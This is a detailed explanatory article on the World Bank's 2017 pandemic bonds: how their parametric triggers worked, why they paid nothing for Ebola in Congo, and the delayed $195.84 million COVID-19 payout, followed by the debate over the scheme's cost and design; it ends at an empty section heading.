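# The World Bank's pandemic bonds and their late payout in COVID-19

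## How the pandemic bonds worked and what had to happen before they paid

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) was a World Bank scheme to send money to the world's poorest countries during large outbreaks of infectious disease. The Bank launched it in 2016 and closed it in April 2021. Most of its money came from "pandemic bonds" and similar contracts, which the Bank sold in June 2017 to private investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a list of numerical conditions. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018–2020, but paid out for COVID-19 in April 2020. The Bank did not renew them when they matured that July.

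### Slow money for Ebola, and a promise

The scheme came out of the West African Ebola epidemic. In March 2014 Guinea told the World Health Organization (WHO) of 49 cases and 29 deaths. Sizeable sums did not reach the response until October, after cases had risen tenfold in three months, according to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* (2017). Donor countries eventually committed some $7 billion. *Options for financing pandemic preparedness* (Osewe, 2017) put the toll at 11,310 deaths and the loss to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone at $2.2 billion of GDP. Osewe wrote that reviews of the response had found emergency instruments rigid and the delivery of aid slow and costly.

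The World Bank decided to arrange outbreak funding in advance through the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF). The Bank estimated that if the PEF had existed in 2014, it could have released about $100 million as early as July of that year. In the Bank's announcement of the bond sale, its president, Jim Yong Kim, said the facility had "the potential to save millions of lives and entire economies" (World Bank, 2017).

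Descriptions of how early the bonds would pay out differed. Madhav (2015), writing for AIR Worldwide, the risk-modelling firm that later modelled the bonds, expected a rapid payout "in the early stages of an epidemic or pandemic". Munich Re, a reinsurer that helped to structure the deal, said the money would fill the gap before large-scale relief funding arrives, which could be months into an outbreak. The Bank's own Ebola example is closer to Munich Re's description, because the payout would have come in July 2014, more than three months after Guinea reported the outbreak.

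### Catastrophe bonds, parametric triggers and basis risk

An ordinary bond is a loan. The buyer hands over the principal, collects interest (the coupon) and gets the principal back on a fixed date. With a catastrophe bond, the buyer loses some or all of the principal if a defined disaster happens before that date, and the money goes to whoever bought the protection. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An insurer or a state agency sponsors the bond, and a company created only for this purpose puts the investors' cash in very safe securities. Investors receive the return on those securities plus a premium from the sponsor. Because the cash is there from the first day, the sponsor faces little risk of not being paid after a disaster. Investors like these bonds because the risk of a disaster has little to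 do with the stock market, though this is less true of a pandemic than of a hurricane.

Whether a bond pays depends on its trigger, the rule for deciding whether the disaster has happened. With an indemnity trigger, the sponsor proves its losses and the bond covers them, much as household insurance does. A parametric trigger uses measurements of the event instead of losses. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) defines it as one or more quantities, each with a threshold, that release the money when they reach those thresholds, singly or jointly. Jamaica, for example, currently has $200 million of protection against named storms, and its payout depends on a storm's central pressure and position on a grid, according to the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*.

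This lets parametric cover pay out within days or weeks, according to Madhav and colleagues, while indemnity cover takes months or even years. The insured party also has little room to inflate a claim.

The drawback of parametric triggers is basis risk, the risk that the payout doesn't match the harm. A bond can pay nothing after a storm wrecks a town because the storm's central pressure narrowly missed the threshold, or pay out after a storm that crossed the threshold but did little damage. Ery and Koch describe a persistent trade-off in which investors tend to favour parametric triggers because they can check them, while sponsors tend to favour indemnity triggers because these track their losses.

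Triggers are harder to design for disease than for storms because, unlike air pressure, the number of confirmed cases depends on how many laboratories a country has. There is also little history on which to base a trigger. Doug Fullam of AIR told Euromoney in 2017 that the next event would probably differ a good deal from past ones, so designers had to avoid making the triggers too specific.

### Who paid whom

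Investors bought $320 million of bonds from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the part of the World Bank that lends to middle-income countries. The IBRD issued them under a programme for notes whose principal is at risk, so it did not need a separate company to issue them. Japan and Germany, and later Australia, paid insurance premiums into a PEF fund, and under a funding agreement investors received these premiums as part of their coupons. The International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, also put money into the PEF.

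If an outbreak met the conditions, the investors' principal would go to the PEF. A steering body would then divide it among affected IDA countries and approved responders such as WHO and UNICEF. Donors were the voting members of that body, and WHO and the Bank were non-voting members. Recipients got the money as grants, which they could spend only on responding in countries the outbreak had already reached, not on preparing for one.

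So the people the insurance protected did not pay for it. Stein and Sridhar (2017) pointed this out in *Health as a “global public good”*, and noted that the PEF's designers also hoped it would eventually start a global market in pandemic insurance.

Swaps provided a further $105 million of cover. A swap counterparty puts up no principal at the start. It collects a premium and pays only if the disaster happens, in this case under the same trigger as the bonds. According to Euromoney, the Bank used both forms because some catastrophe-bond funds may hold only natural-disaster risk, while insurers and reinsurers might prefer a swap. Together, the bonds and swaps made up the PEF's $425 million insurance window. The PEF also had a much smaller cash window, which Germany started with €50 million. The steering body could release that money at its discretion for diseases the insurance did not cover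 or for outbreaks that did not meet its conditions.

### The two classes of cover

The Bank split the insurance into two layers with different diseases and different odds.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza; coronavirus, for up to 16.67% of the class | Coronavirus; filoviruses (Ebola, Marburg); Lassa fever; Rift Valley fever; Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
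| Bond coupon, according to the Bank | Six-month LIBOR + 6.50% | Six-month LIBOR + 11.10% |
| Price in the trade press | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Modelled chance of a payout, per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss, per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |

LIBOR was the benchmark rate at which large banks lent to one another. Both classes of bonds matured on 15 July 2020, and the World Bank could extend them month by month for up to a year.

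The two modelled rates come from AIR, whose model simulated a million outbreaks day by day across 24,000 municipalities, with separate figures for seven age groups and two genders. The chance of a payout is the probability that investors lose any principal in a given year. The expected loss is the average share of principal they lose per year, including years with no loss. If each year is independent, the chance of a payout over the three-year term is about 14% for Class A and 26% for Class B. These odds were deliberately high. Michael Bennett, who ran the deal in the Bank's treasury, told Euromoney that bonds meant to provide money during an outbreak implied a higher expected loss than bonds that only cover insurers against extreme mortality.

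On AIR's numbers, Class A buyers were mainly taking on the risk of a flu pandemic. Dividing the expected loss by the chance of a payout gives the average loss when a payout occurs, which was about 73% of principal for Class A. A coronavirus could cost that class at most 16.67%, so the average could be that high only if influenza accounted for at least two-thirds of the modelled payouts.

The table has two prices for the same bonds, and the gap between them is 0.4 points in both classes. Euromoney printed both pairs in one sentence and called them equivalent. So did the market, apparently: Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a page in a trade directory of catastrophe bonds, has only the higher pair. Since Class B was about twice as risky as Class A, a constant gap can hardly be a charge for pandemic risk. It looks like the IBRD's own borrowing cost. At the launch Reuters reported, as *NEWS – Agencies*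 summarised it, that bondholders would get "the equivalent of the insurance premium plus a funding spread". A borrower with the IBRD's top credit rating can raise money below LIBOR, which would make the spread negative. For Class A the sum would then be

$$\text{LIBOR} - 0.4\% + 6.9\% = \text{LIBOR} + 6.5\%.$$

On this reading 6.9% and 11.5% are the price of the insurance, and the Bank's lower figures are what investors earned above LIBOR.

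The premiums that donors paid roughly support this. If the swaps carried the same rates as the bonds, 6.9% on $275 million and 11.5% on $150 million comes to $36.2 million a year, or just under $109 million over three years. The lower pair of rates gives about $104 million. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) puts the premiums paid at $107.2 million. I would not expect an exact match, because a payout ends the premiums on the principal it wipes out.

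### The conditions for a coronavirus payout

An outbreak had to meet every condition at the same time before the bonds paid. Meenan counts seven conditions in *The future of pandemic financing*, but the World Bank's list for coronavirus has six. The seventh may be the requirement that the outbreak affect at least one IDA or IBRD country, which Euromoney reported in March 2020 in *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. All the figures had to come from WHO. When Iran's government announced 26 deaths, Artemis pointed out that they would not count until WHO had reported them.

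The running total of cases had to reach 250. For a disease that spreads easily this was a low bar.

For Class B to start paying out, combined deaths in IDA and IBRD countries also had to reach 250. Class A had a higher threshold, which the rating agency DBRS Morningstar gave as more than 2,500 deaths in a text published by Next Finance as *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. *Pricing Pandemic Bonds under Hull–White & Stochastic Logistic Growth Model* (Manathunga and Deng, 2023) also lists 2,500. For most of the diseases, the payout rose in steps with the death toll. For Ebola, Artemis reports that Class B would lose 30% of its principal at one step and 60% at a later one.

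At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak before the bonds could pay, however fast it grew. The earliest possible payout therefore depended on the start date, which for COVID-19 was 31 December 2019.

The bonds could pay only if the disease had killed at least 20 people in each of at least two countries. They would pay nothing for an epidemic inside one country, whatever its size. Madhav and colleagues describe the PEF's objective as financing multi-country epidemics rather than single-country outbreaks, so this exclusion was deliberate.

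Confirmed cases had to exceed 20% of all reported cases. This requirement was presumably meant to prevent payouts based on rumour or misdiagnosis. It also made a payout harder to trigger in countries with few laboratories, and the PEF's beneficiaries were the countries most likely to lack them.

One condition for payout was that cases in IDA and IBRD countries be "growing at an exponential rate", in the Bank's wording, and AIR, now acting as the calculation agent, had to confirm this. Meenan describes the test as an acceleration of newly reported cases over a 12-week period. *Pandemic bonds* (2021), an explainer from the British Government Actuary's Department, describes it as cases growing at a faster rate over time. These descriptions do not quite agree. Cases that rise by 100 in one week, 200 in the next and 300 in the third are accelerating, but their growth is not exponential. The descriptions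 alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a borderline outbreak would pass.

Research on pricing the bonds contains a formula, though it is a stand-in. Manathunga and Deng list the Bank's condition simply as a growth rate above zero, and then define a growth rate for a bond of their own design. Brandão (2024), in *Pandemic Bond Pricing*, reuses their definition and writes it as

$$G(t) = MA_I(t) - 1.5333\,\sigma_I(t),$$

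where $MA_I(t)$ is the average number of new infections a day over the past week and $\sigma_I(t)$ is the standard deviation of new infections over that week. The condition holds when $G(t)$ is above zero. A steady 100 new cases a day gives $G = 100$ and passes, although nothing is growing faster. The same 700 cases, reported in one batch after six days of zeros, give a figure well below zero and fail. The formula picks out steady reporting more than acceleration, and nobody should take it for the rule in the contract.

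### Where AIR counted, and how long it took

AIR measured growth over IDA and IBRD countries together, but only IDA countries could receive money, which created an unusual kind of basis risk. Euromoney counted 77 countries in the IDA group and about 90 more territories, including China, that came in through the IBRD. (For pandemic influenza, cases anywhere in the world counted.) Counting IBRD countries could help the poorest countries, because deaths in a middle-income country could push an outbreak over the threshold before the disease had spread far among the poorest. But if a large middle-income country brought its epidemic under control, its falling numbers could hold down growth for the whole group while cases in IDA countries were climbing.

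To calculate growth for each week, AIR needed WHO's data for that week and the next, and it published its report three days after the second week ended. If growth failed the test, AIR repeated the calculation for the following week. With twelve weeks of waiting and two of measurement, no coronavirus payout could come before about the hundredth day. Euromoney calculated that the earliest possible reporting date for COVID-19 was 9 April 2020. Artemis expected the swaps to pay out five business days after the trigger, and the bonds ordinarily on the next monthly interest date.

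The World Bank estimated that the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility could have paid out for Ebola in July 2014, about a hundred days after Guinea reported its outbreak in March. The wait was part of the design from the beginning, though it may not have suited a coronavirus.

### What a coronavirus could pay

The most that a coronavirus outbreak could release was 16.67% of Class A and all of Class B, with bonds and swaps losing the same share:

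$$0.1667 \times (\$225\text{m} + \$50\text{m}) + (\$95\text{m} + \$55\text{m}) = \$45.84\text{m} + \$150\text{m} = \$195.84\text{m}.$$

Bondholders would provide $132.5 million of this, and the swap counterparties would provide the rest. The other $229 million of the insurance window could be paid out only for influenza.

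## What happened in the Congo Ebola outbreaks and in COVID-19

### Ebola in Congo

In May 2018, less than a year after the bond sale, the Democratic Republic of Congo had an outbreak of Ebola, one of the diseases covered by Class B. It was the country's ninth, and responders contained it within months. The tenth began that August and became the second worst Ebola outbreak on record, after the West African epidemic. According to the World Bank, it was one of only three outbreaks that led to an Event Eligibility Notice, the document that opened formal monitoring for a payout. The other two were Lassa fever in Nigeria in 2018 and COVID-19.

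By December 2018, confirmed deaths in the tenth outbreak had passed the threshold at which Class B would lose 30% of its principal. Bondholders' share of that loss would be $28.5 million, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Ebola deaths meet part of pandemic bond trigger requirement*. *The devil’s in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives $45 million at 250 confirmed deaths, which is 30% of the whole class with the swaps included. In June 2019, confirmed deaths stood at almost 1,400, past the threshold for a 60% loss. On the same arithmetic, that loss would be $57 million for bondholders and $90 million for the whole class.

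The insurance window paid none of it, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country and nearly all the deaths were in one. The virus reached Uganda that June, but in August Strohecker reported for Reuters that two people had died there, compared with more than 1,800 in Congo. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* points out that more people may have died in Uganda than the records show. Even 20 recorded deaths might not have been enough, because new cases also had to pass the growth test, and Artemis noted in June that nobody had yet ruled on whether they did.

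The toll kept rising. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* later put it at 2,169 deaths and 3,243 cases, and the bonds had still not paid out. By then WHO had declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), its formal alarm for outbreaks that threaten other countries. The declaration did not affect the bondholders because the payout criteria did not include any statement by WHO. The Center for Global Development corrected some of the scheme's critics on this point.

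The money that reached the Congo response came from the cash window, which released $11.4 million in 2018 for the ninth outbreak and $50 million in 2019 for the tenth, $61.4 million in total. At the Congolese government's request, the money went directly to WHO and UNICEF. According to Tacheva and colleagues, the government had to send a response plan with its 2019 request and specify how it would be carried out. They also quote Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who said in 2019 that $31 million had been paid so far. About half of the total must therefore have been paid later.

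Donors were meant to refill the cash window every year, but they had not done so in 2020 when Zhu examined the scheme that spring in *Review of the World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) Pandemic Bond*.

### COVID-19, date by date

For the purposes of the bonds, COVID-19 began on the day China told WHO about the outbreak. The table counts days from then.

| Date | Days after start | Event |
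|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | Start of the event |
| 30 January 2020 | 30 | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 27 February | 58 | Iran's government reports more than 20 deaths |
| 11 March | 71 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 23–24 March | 83–84 | The twelve-week wait ends |
| 9 April | 100 | AIR's first report finds growth insufficient |
| 16 April | 107 | AIR's second report finds growth satisfied from 31 March |
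| 24 April | 115 | Swap money reaches the PEF |
| 27 April | 118 | Steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
| 15 May | 136 | Bond money reaches the PEF |
| 30 September | 274 | The whole payout has gone to the beneficiary countries |

On 30 January 2020, WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal step under international health rules. Its description of COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March had no comparable legal force. Neither affected the bonds, just as WHO's emergency declaration for Ebola had not.

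The outbreak was large enough for a payout well before the twelve-week waiting period ended. On 25 February, WHO reported 80,239 confirmed cases and 2,700 deaths, nearly all in China, so the death toll had passed the thresholds for both classes. Two days later, Iran became the second country with more than 20 deaths, according to its government. The remaining conditions were the waiting period, the growth test and the share of confirmed cases, which AIR assessed over the same weeks as growth.

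Investors already expected losses. In late February bids for Class B bonds averaged 45 to 55 cents on the dollar, and by 2 March some were as low as 5 cents, according to Artemis. Some bids for Class A fell to between 75 and 80 cents, although a coronavirus could reduce the repayment on those bonds by at most 16.67 cents on the dollar. Perhaps buyers also feared a flu pandemic, or wanted a discount for a bond they would struggle to resell. The market was thin, and prices came from a handful of specialised dealers.

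Zhu appears to have misread its source, Euromoney, in writing that the Bank amended the trigger conditions on 5 and 6 March. Euromoney's log of updates describes the 5 March change as a correction to its own article and the 6 March change as a clarification from the Bank.

### China and the first refusal

On 22 March, near the end of the waiting period, WHO counted 292,142 cases across 187 countries and territories. AIR still found on 9 April that growth in the eligible countries was not "exponential". Its findings bound both the Bank and the investors. Professional investors had disagreed beforehand about the outcome, with one asset manager's calculations pointing to a loss and another's not, according to a Bloomberg story that ran in Gulf Times as *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic*.

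The explanation is China, whose cases counted towards growth because it borrows from the IBRD. AIR's first calculation covered the twelve weeks from 31 December to 23 March. DBRS Morningstar (2020) noted that the jump in Chinese cases, and their levelling off by mid-February, dominated that period. Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet* likewise reported that China's decline had outweighed the more recent growth elsewhere. The decline was in new cases, and China's total was still rising slowly.

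To see how this can happen, suppose China's new cases fall from 20,000 a week to 500, while those in all the other eligible countries rise from 500 to 15,000. The total drops from 20,500 to 15,500, although cases outside China have grown thirtyfold. If the other countries report 25,000 cases the following week and China again reports 500, the total rises to 25,500 and is growing again. AIR's formula was more complicated, but it also added the countries' cases together before measuring growth.

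AIR's second report, which used data from 31 March to 13 April, found the condition satisfied from 31 March. DBRS Morningstar had thought this might not happen until late May, when the twelve weeks under review would begin on 24 February and exclude most of China's wave. Moving the calculation forward by a week could not have removed that wave, which peaked in February. More likely, cases were by then rising fast enough in countries such as Iran, Brazil, Turkey and Russia to outweigh it. Meenan writes that the bonds might easily not have paid if the new cases reported by WHO had followed a slightly different path.

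With every condition met, the insurance window paid its coronavirus maximum of $195.84 million, most of it from Class B.

### Waiting, calculating and paying

It took 274 days from the start of the event until the last of the money had been transferred. They divide into three stages:

- **Waiting period: 84 days.** This was the twelve-week minimum, from 31 December to 24 March. Artemis dates its end to 23 March, which is right if 31 December counts as the first day.
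- **Calculation: 23 days.** AIR took 16 days to reach its first finding and another seven to reach its second.
- **Disbursement: up to 167 days.** This runs from AIR's second report on 16 April to 30 September, by which time the Bank had transferred everything. Some countries got their money much sooner.

Press counts of the delay vary because they stop at different points. Bloomberg's *Coronavirus Triggers $133 Million Writedown on Pandemic Bonds* (2020) gives 136 days until the bond money arrived. The earlier Bloomberg story gave 122 days until AIR's first decision, but that decision came 100 days after 31 December.

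China's effect on the growth result delayed the decision by only a week, but it may have delayed the bond money for longer. Bondholders normally paid on a monthly interest date, the 15th, and 15 April fell between AIR's two reports. It is unclear whether a positive finding on 9 April would have left enough time to use that date.

The swap counterparties' $63.34 million arrived on 24 April and the bondholders' $132.51 million on 15 May, according to the World Bank's trustee page, *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. In *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, Artemis had expected the Bank to find a way to release the bond money before the interest date, but it did not.

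On 27 April, with only about a third of the money in hand, the steering body allocated the full sum to 64 countries. Each would get between $1 million and $15 million, depending on its population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile states and those in conflict. The average was just over $3 million. The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More Than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) said that payments could begin the following week, as governments sent in their requests.

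The bond money had arrived by mid-May, but the Bank needed up to four and a half months more to pass all of it on. By late July, the countries with grants included Cambodia, Fiji, Laos, Mongolia, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea, Timor-Leste and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *US$195 Million Pandemic Funds for Poor Countries to Fight COVID-19* (2020). Some of the money went through WHO, UNICEF and other approved agencies instead of governments.

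### How far the virus had spread in the poorest countries

The Bank answered complaints about lateness by saying that the money came early for the countries it was meant for. When all the conditions were met, IDA countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total.

That figure is for 31 March, the date from which AIR found the growth condition met. AIR's report and the first payment came later. By 24 April, when the first cash reached the PEF, IDA countries had reported 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many. Reported cases had doubled about every eight days, though some of the increase may reflect wider testing. IDA countries still had only 1.34% of the world's cases, because the disease was growing quickly elsewhere too.

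The virus was also already widespread. Meenan notes that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, an average of only about 79 each. If Euromoney's count of 77 IDA countries is right, about three in four had detected the disease before the conditions were met. The true numbers were probably higher in countries with little testing.

### No second issue

The Bank had meant to sell more of these bonds. In April 2019, during the Congo outbreak, it advertised for a modelling firm to help develop "PEF 2.0". Ideas for the new version included more flexible payout thresholds and a larger group of donors, according to Tacheva and colleagues. The Bank expected to market it around May 2020.

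On 6 July 2020 the Financial Times reported that the Bank had shelved a second sale of pandemic bonds. *World Bank ditches second round of pandemic bonds* (KFF, 2020) quotes a spokesperson who told the newspaper there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0". The existing bonds and swaps matured on 15 July, and the Bank did not renew them. Class A bondholders were due the $187.5 million left after the COVID-19 payout, and Class B bondholders were due nothing.

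In December, Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reported that there would still be no second round. The Bank formally closed the PEF on 30 April 2021 and, according to Tacheva and colleagues, gave no explanation.

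## Whether the bonds were the wrong tool or a good tool badly built

The World Bank gave no reason for closing the PEF, but other people suggested many. Some thought the Bank should never have bought this kind of insurance. The people who designed and sold it mostly called it a reasonable first try, and a third group liked the idea but blamed the trigger.

### The case that the Bank did not need it

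Olga Jonas worked at the World Bank for more than three decades and helped coordinate its response to avian flu. In an interview for Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*, she said the Bank did not need extra money for pandemics, because IDA had ample reserves and made new loans worth $27 billion a year. She thought the Bank and the countries that would have to spend the money lacked preparation instead. She also argued that a government that can borrow should do so before it buys insurance, which costs more. She told Insurance Journal that because private investors had to find the bonds acceptable, the bonds had to pay out late and under complicated conditions "to reduce the probability that the financing would be triggered".

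In January 2015, when Jim Yong Kim introduced the bonds to a university audience, he quoted Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and World Bank chief economist, on the value of investing in health. Five years later Summers called the bonds "a dumb idea" in an email to a Harvard colleague and compared them to "me insuring my toaster". The comparison draws on the standard point that an insurance policy costs more on average than it pays back, so it makes sense only for a loss the buyer would struggle to absorb, such as the loss of a house.

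Susan Erikson, a professor of health science at Simon Fraser University, raised an objection that a better trigger would not resolve. In *Global health futures?* (2019), she asked whether investors should be able to make money speculating on pandemics if no other emergency money is available. She worries that responsibility for public health will pass from governments to financiers, who need a return. She does not demand a ban. According to Tacheva and colleagues, she wants public negotiation of the triggers and payout rules that put sick people before investors. She later wrote a book about the bonds, *Investable! When Pandemic Risk Meets Speculative Finance* (2025).

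### The defence from the people who built it

Kim told Insurance Journal that governments and donors had been unreliable sources of money for sudden emergencies. The PEF's funds may have been too small, he said, but "it was the most we could raise at that time". Gunther Kraut, who heads epidemic risk at Munich Re, defended the high premiums as the price of the risk and said his company had "a broader vision than just doing the PEF transaction". Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re said a first attempt is never perfect, and that the idea of arranging money in advance under fixed rules was still sound. Kraut and Menzinger both thought the PEF had helped to start a market, partly because others could reuse its risk models.

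Their companies helped structure the deal and had an interest in selling more cover like it. But the PEF had two official aims, to provide money for outbreaks and to create a market for such cover. Daniel Clarke and Joanne Meusz of the Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on disaster finance, point out that the facility could have met both aims even if it overpaid for its insurance. They think it should have aimed only to provide money for outbreaks.

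The defence is harder to reconcile with what Kim had promised. In 2017 he told a meeting of anthropologists that when Ebola next appeared, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to stop it. Only the cash window could have provided money that early. Mukesh Chawla, the PEF's coordinator at the Bank, defended the bonds more carefully during the Congo outbreak, describing early funding that would fill a gap after the initial outbreak in BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of ‘Ebola bonds’ slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019). Andrew Baker, a lawyer at Brown Rudnick, thought much of the disappointment came from marketing the bonds as a way to contain an outbreak immediately.

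### The case for keeping the idea and changing the trigger

Conor Meenan, also of the Centre for Disaster Protection, called the PEF meticulously designed and its modelling state of the art. He attributed its slowness and complexity at least partly to the growth condition, and thought the designers had gone "a little too far, too quickly". He would have started with something simple. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said, "We can't abandon the concept because the first effort failed." In *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, Clarke also wanted to improve the scheme rather than discard it.

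GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* cites green bonds as a precedent. The European Investment Bank drew criticism for a complicated climate-themed note in 2007, and by 2019 the green bond market had grown to almost $250 billion. The comparison is weak because the holder of an ordinary green bond doesn't lose principal when the climate gets worse. The magazine's better examples are the earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru.

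Ritchie and Plant, writing for the Center for Global Development in April 2020, agreed partly with Summers and partly with Meenan. They considered parametric insurance a sound idea that had worked for Caribbean and African governments, but they thought the World Bank was the wrong buyer because it was paying to remove a risk it could easily bear.

Kim and Summers both said the PEF deserved study, and Meenan's colleague Zoë Scott suggested that donors commission an independent evaluation. Several of the disagreements depend on facts that such an evaluation could check.

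### What the cover cost

The prices and modelled losses from the bond sale give a rough measure of value. The table again assumes that the swaps carried the same rates as the bonds, an assumption consistent with the $107.2 million in premiums the World Bank reports.

| | Class A | Class B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | $275m | $150m | $425m |
| Price of cover, per year | 6.9% | 11.5% | – |
| Premium per year | $18.98m | $17.25m | $36.23m |
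| Modelled expected loss, per year | 3.57% | 7.74% | – |
| Expected payout per year | $9.82m | $11.61m | $21.43m |
| Premium ÷ expected payout | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Donors therefore paid about $1.70 for each dollar they could expect back. Global Health Advocates, a campaign group that Tacheva and colleagues cite, counted other fees and put the cost at $39 million a year for $20 million of expected cover, or almost $2 per dollar.

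A ratio above one is normal because investors want to be paid for taking the risk. The World Bank's 2026 storm bond for Jamaica pays a margin of 6.75% against an expected loss of 2.48%, a ratio of 2.7. Ratios tend to be higher for rarer disasters, so it also helps to compare the gap between margin and expected loss, which is 4.3 percentage points for Jamaica, 3.3 for Class A and 3.8 for Class B. Market prices change from year to year, but this comparison gives little support to Stein and Sridhar's 2017 warning that donors might be overcharged. If the Bank paid too much, it was because it chose to use catastrophe bonds, not because these were priced unusually high for their type.

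Competition among buyers also lowered the rates on the bonds. According to Artemis, the Bank first offered 7.25–8% for Class A and 12.25–13% for Class B, then sold both below those ranges.

### Why one payout does not settle the price

The size of the payout doesn't show that the insurance was good value when donors bought it. Meenan notes that the payout exceeded the public money invested. It came to $195.84 million, about 1.8 times what donors had put in, but on AIR's figures they could expect at most about $64 million over the three years. They got three times that because a pandemic happened. Ritchie and Plant compare this to winning the lottery, which doesn't make the ticket a good bet. By the same logic, three years with no payout would not have made the insurance a bad purchase.

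A single payout is also only weak evidence about whether AIR had the odds right, though it favors higher estimates over lower ones. The chance of at least one Class B payout in three years was 14% if the true annual chance was 5%, 26% if it was AIR's estimate of 9.44%, and 49% if it was 20%.

In a BMJ paper, Bangin Brim and Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics (LSE) applied the bonds' payout criteria to outbreaks since 2006. Only two, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in West Africa, would have triggered the insurance, according to LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019). Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* reports that they studied 60 outbreaks. Brim and Wenham concluded that the criteria were too stringent to protect global health, and pointed out that WHO's and the UN's emergency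 funds had paid out consistently.

The back-test can also be used to check the bonds' pricing. Two payouts in just under 14 years is about 15% a year. Both were for Class B diseases, and AIR had put the chance of a Class B payout at 9.44%. Two events are far too few to fix the rate, but the back-test gives no sign that AIR exaggerated the chance of a payout. Even a fairly priced policy can pay too rarely to be much use to a health ministry.

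The list omits the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which falls within the period. According to Insurance Journal, one condition for influenza was 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. Either that pandemic failed some other condition or the back-test did not cover flu. An independent modeller could check by running the full contract terms, including the size of each payout, on the data available in 2017. If the true expected payout was half of AIR's figure, donors paid $3.40 per dollar of expected payout instead of $1.70.

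### What investors earned

Insurance Journal reports that investors earned $96 million in interest. This is close to the $107.2 million that donors paid, but the two figures measure different things. The interest figure leaves out the swaps, and it includes the ordinary return on the investors' own cash. At the Bank's coupon rates, the margin above LIBOR on the bonds was

$$6.5\% \times \$225\text{m} + 11.1\% \times \$95\text{m} = \$25.17\text{m a year},$$

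or $75.5 million over three years. The other $20 million or so works out at about 2% a year on $320 million, which is roughly what safe investments paid at the time.

The same calculation suggests that two figures critics cited in 2019 as payments to date were totals for the full term. Jonas wrote that the PEF had "already paid around $75.5 million to bondholders as premiums", but that is the margin for all three years. Brim and Wenham said investors had received $114.5 million by mid-2019, but Clarke and Meusz give that as the whole amount raised for the insurance window. Two years of premiums on the bonds and swaps together would have been only about $72 million.

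Bondholders lost $132.5 million of principal against that $96 million of interest. At the rates above, Class A holders finished about $21 million ahead and Class B holders about $57 million behind. Pension funds were the largest group of Class B buyers, with 42.1% of the bonds according to the World Bank. The overall loss is evidence against the view that the bonds were free money for investors, but it doesn't settle Erikson's question of whether investors should have a financial stake in an epidemic at all.

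### Who wanted the strict conditions

An outbreak had to meet every condition at once, so each added condition either reduced the chance of a payout or left it unchanged. Jonas and Meenan agree that the strict conditions kept the price down, but they differ over whether investors insisted on them.

Jonas argued that an earlier trigger would have cost much more because there was so little data on how epidemics start. This plausibly explains the twelve-week wait, but it explains the growth condition less well. Meenan doubts that investors demanded that condition. No earlier deal had one, so investors would not have missed it. The condition also made their risk of losing money harder to judge and gave them an excuse to charge more. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which bought some of the bonds, partly supports this. He told Insurance Journal that the reporting was "very complex" and that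 investors had never before had to study how WHO responds to outbreaks.

The sale suggests that investors would accept more than a small chance of loss if the premium was high enough. Class B was almost twice as likely to pay out as Class A, yet investors bought it at a lower premium than the Bank had first offered. The donors' budget was probably the tighter limit. At a ratio of premium to expected payout of 1.7, $36 million a year buys about $21 million of expected payout, however the designers arrange it. To double the chance of a payout, donors would have had to pay twice as much or accept half the cover.

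Meenan suggests the growth condition may also have been meant to show whether an outbreak was getting worse, and to direct the money to the period before large-scale aid arrived. He admits this is speculation, because the designers made their decisions in private. AIR's simulations with and without the condition would show how much it reduced the chance of a payout, and draft terms from before the sale would show who asked for it. After the twelve-week wait, testing for growth in COVID-19 took just over three more weeks, including the extra week after the first test failed.

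Delay makes an outbreak more expensive to contain, and the premium does not include that expense. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and after that as much as $490 million in a single month. Clarke would prefer a simpler scheme that paid more often for small outbreaks, and accepts that it would need more funding.

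### Whether the poorest countries needed this money

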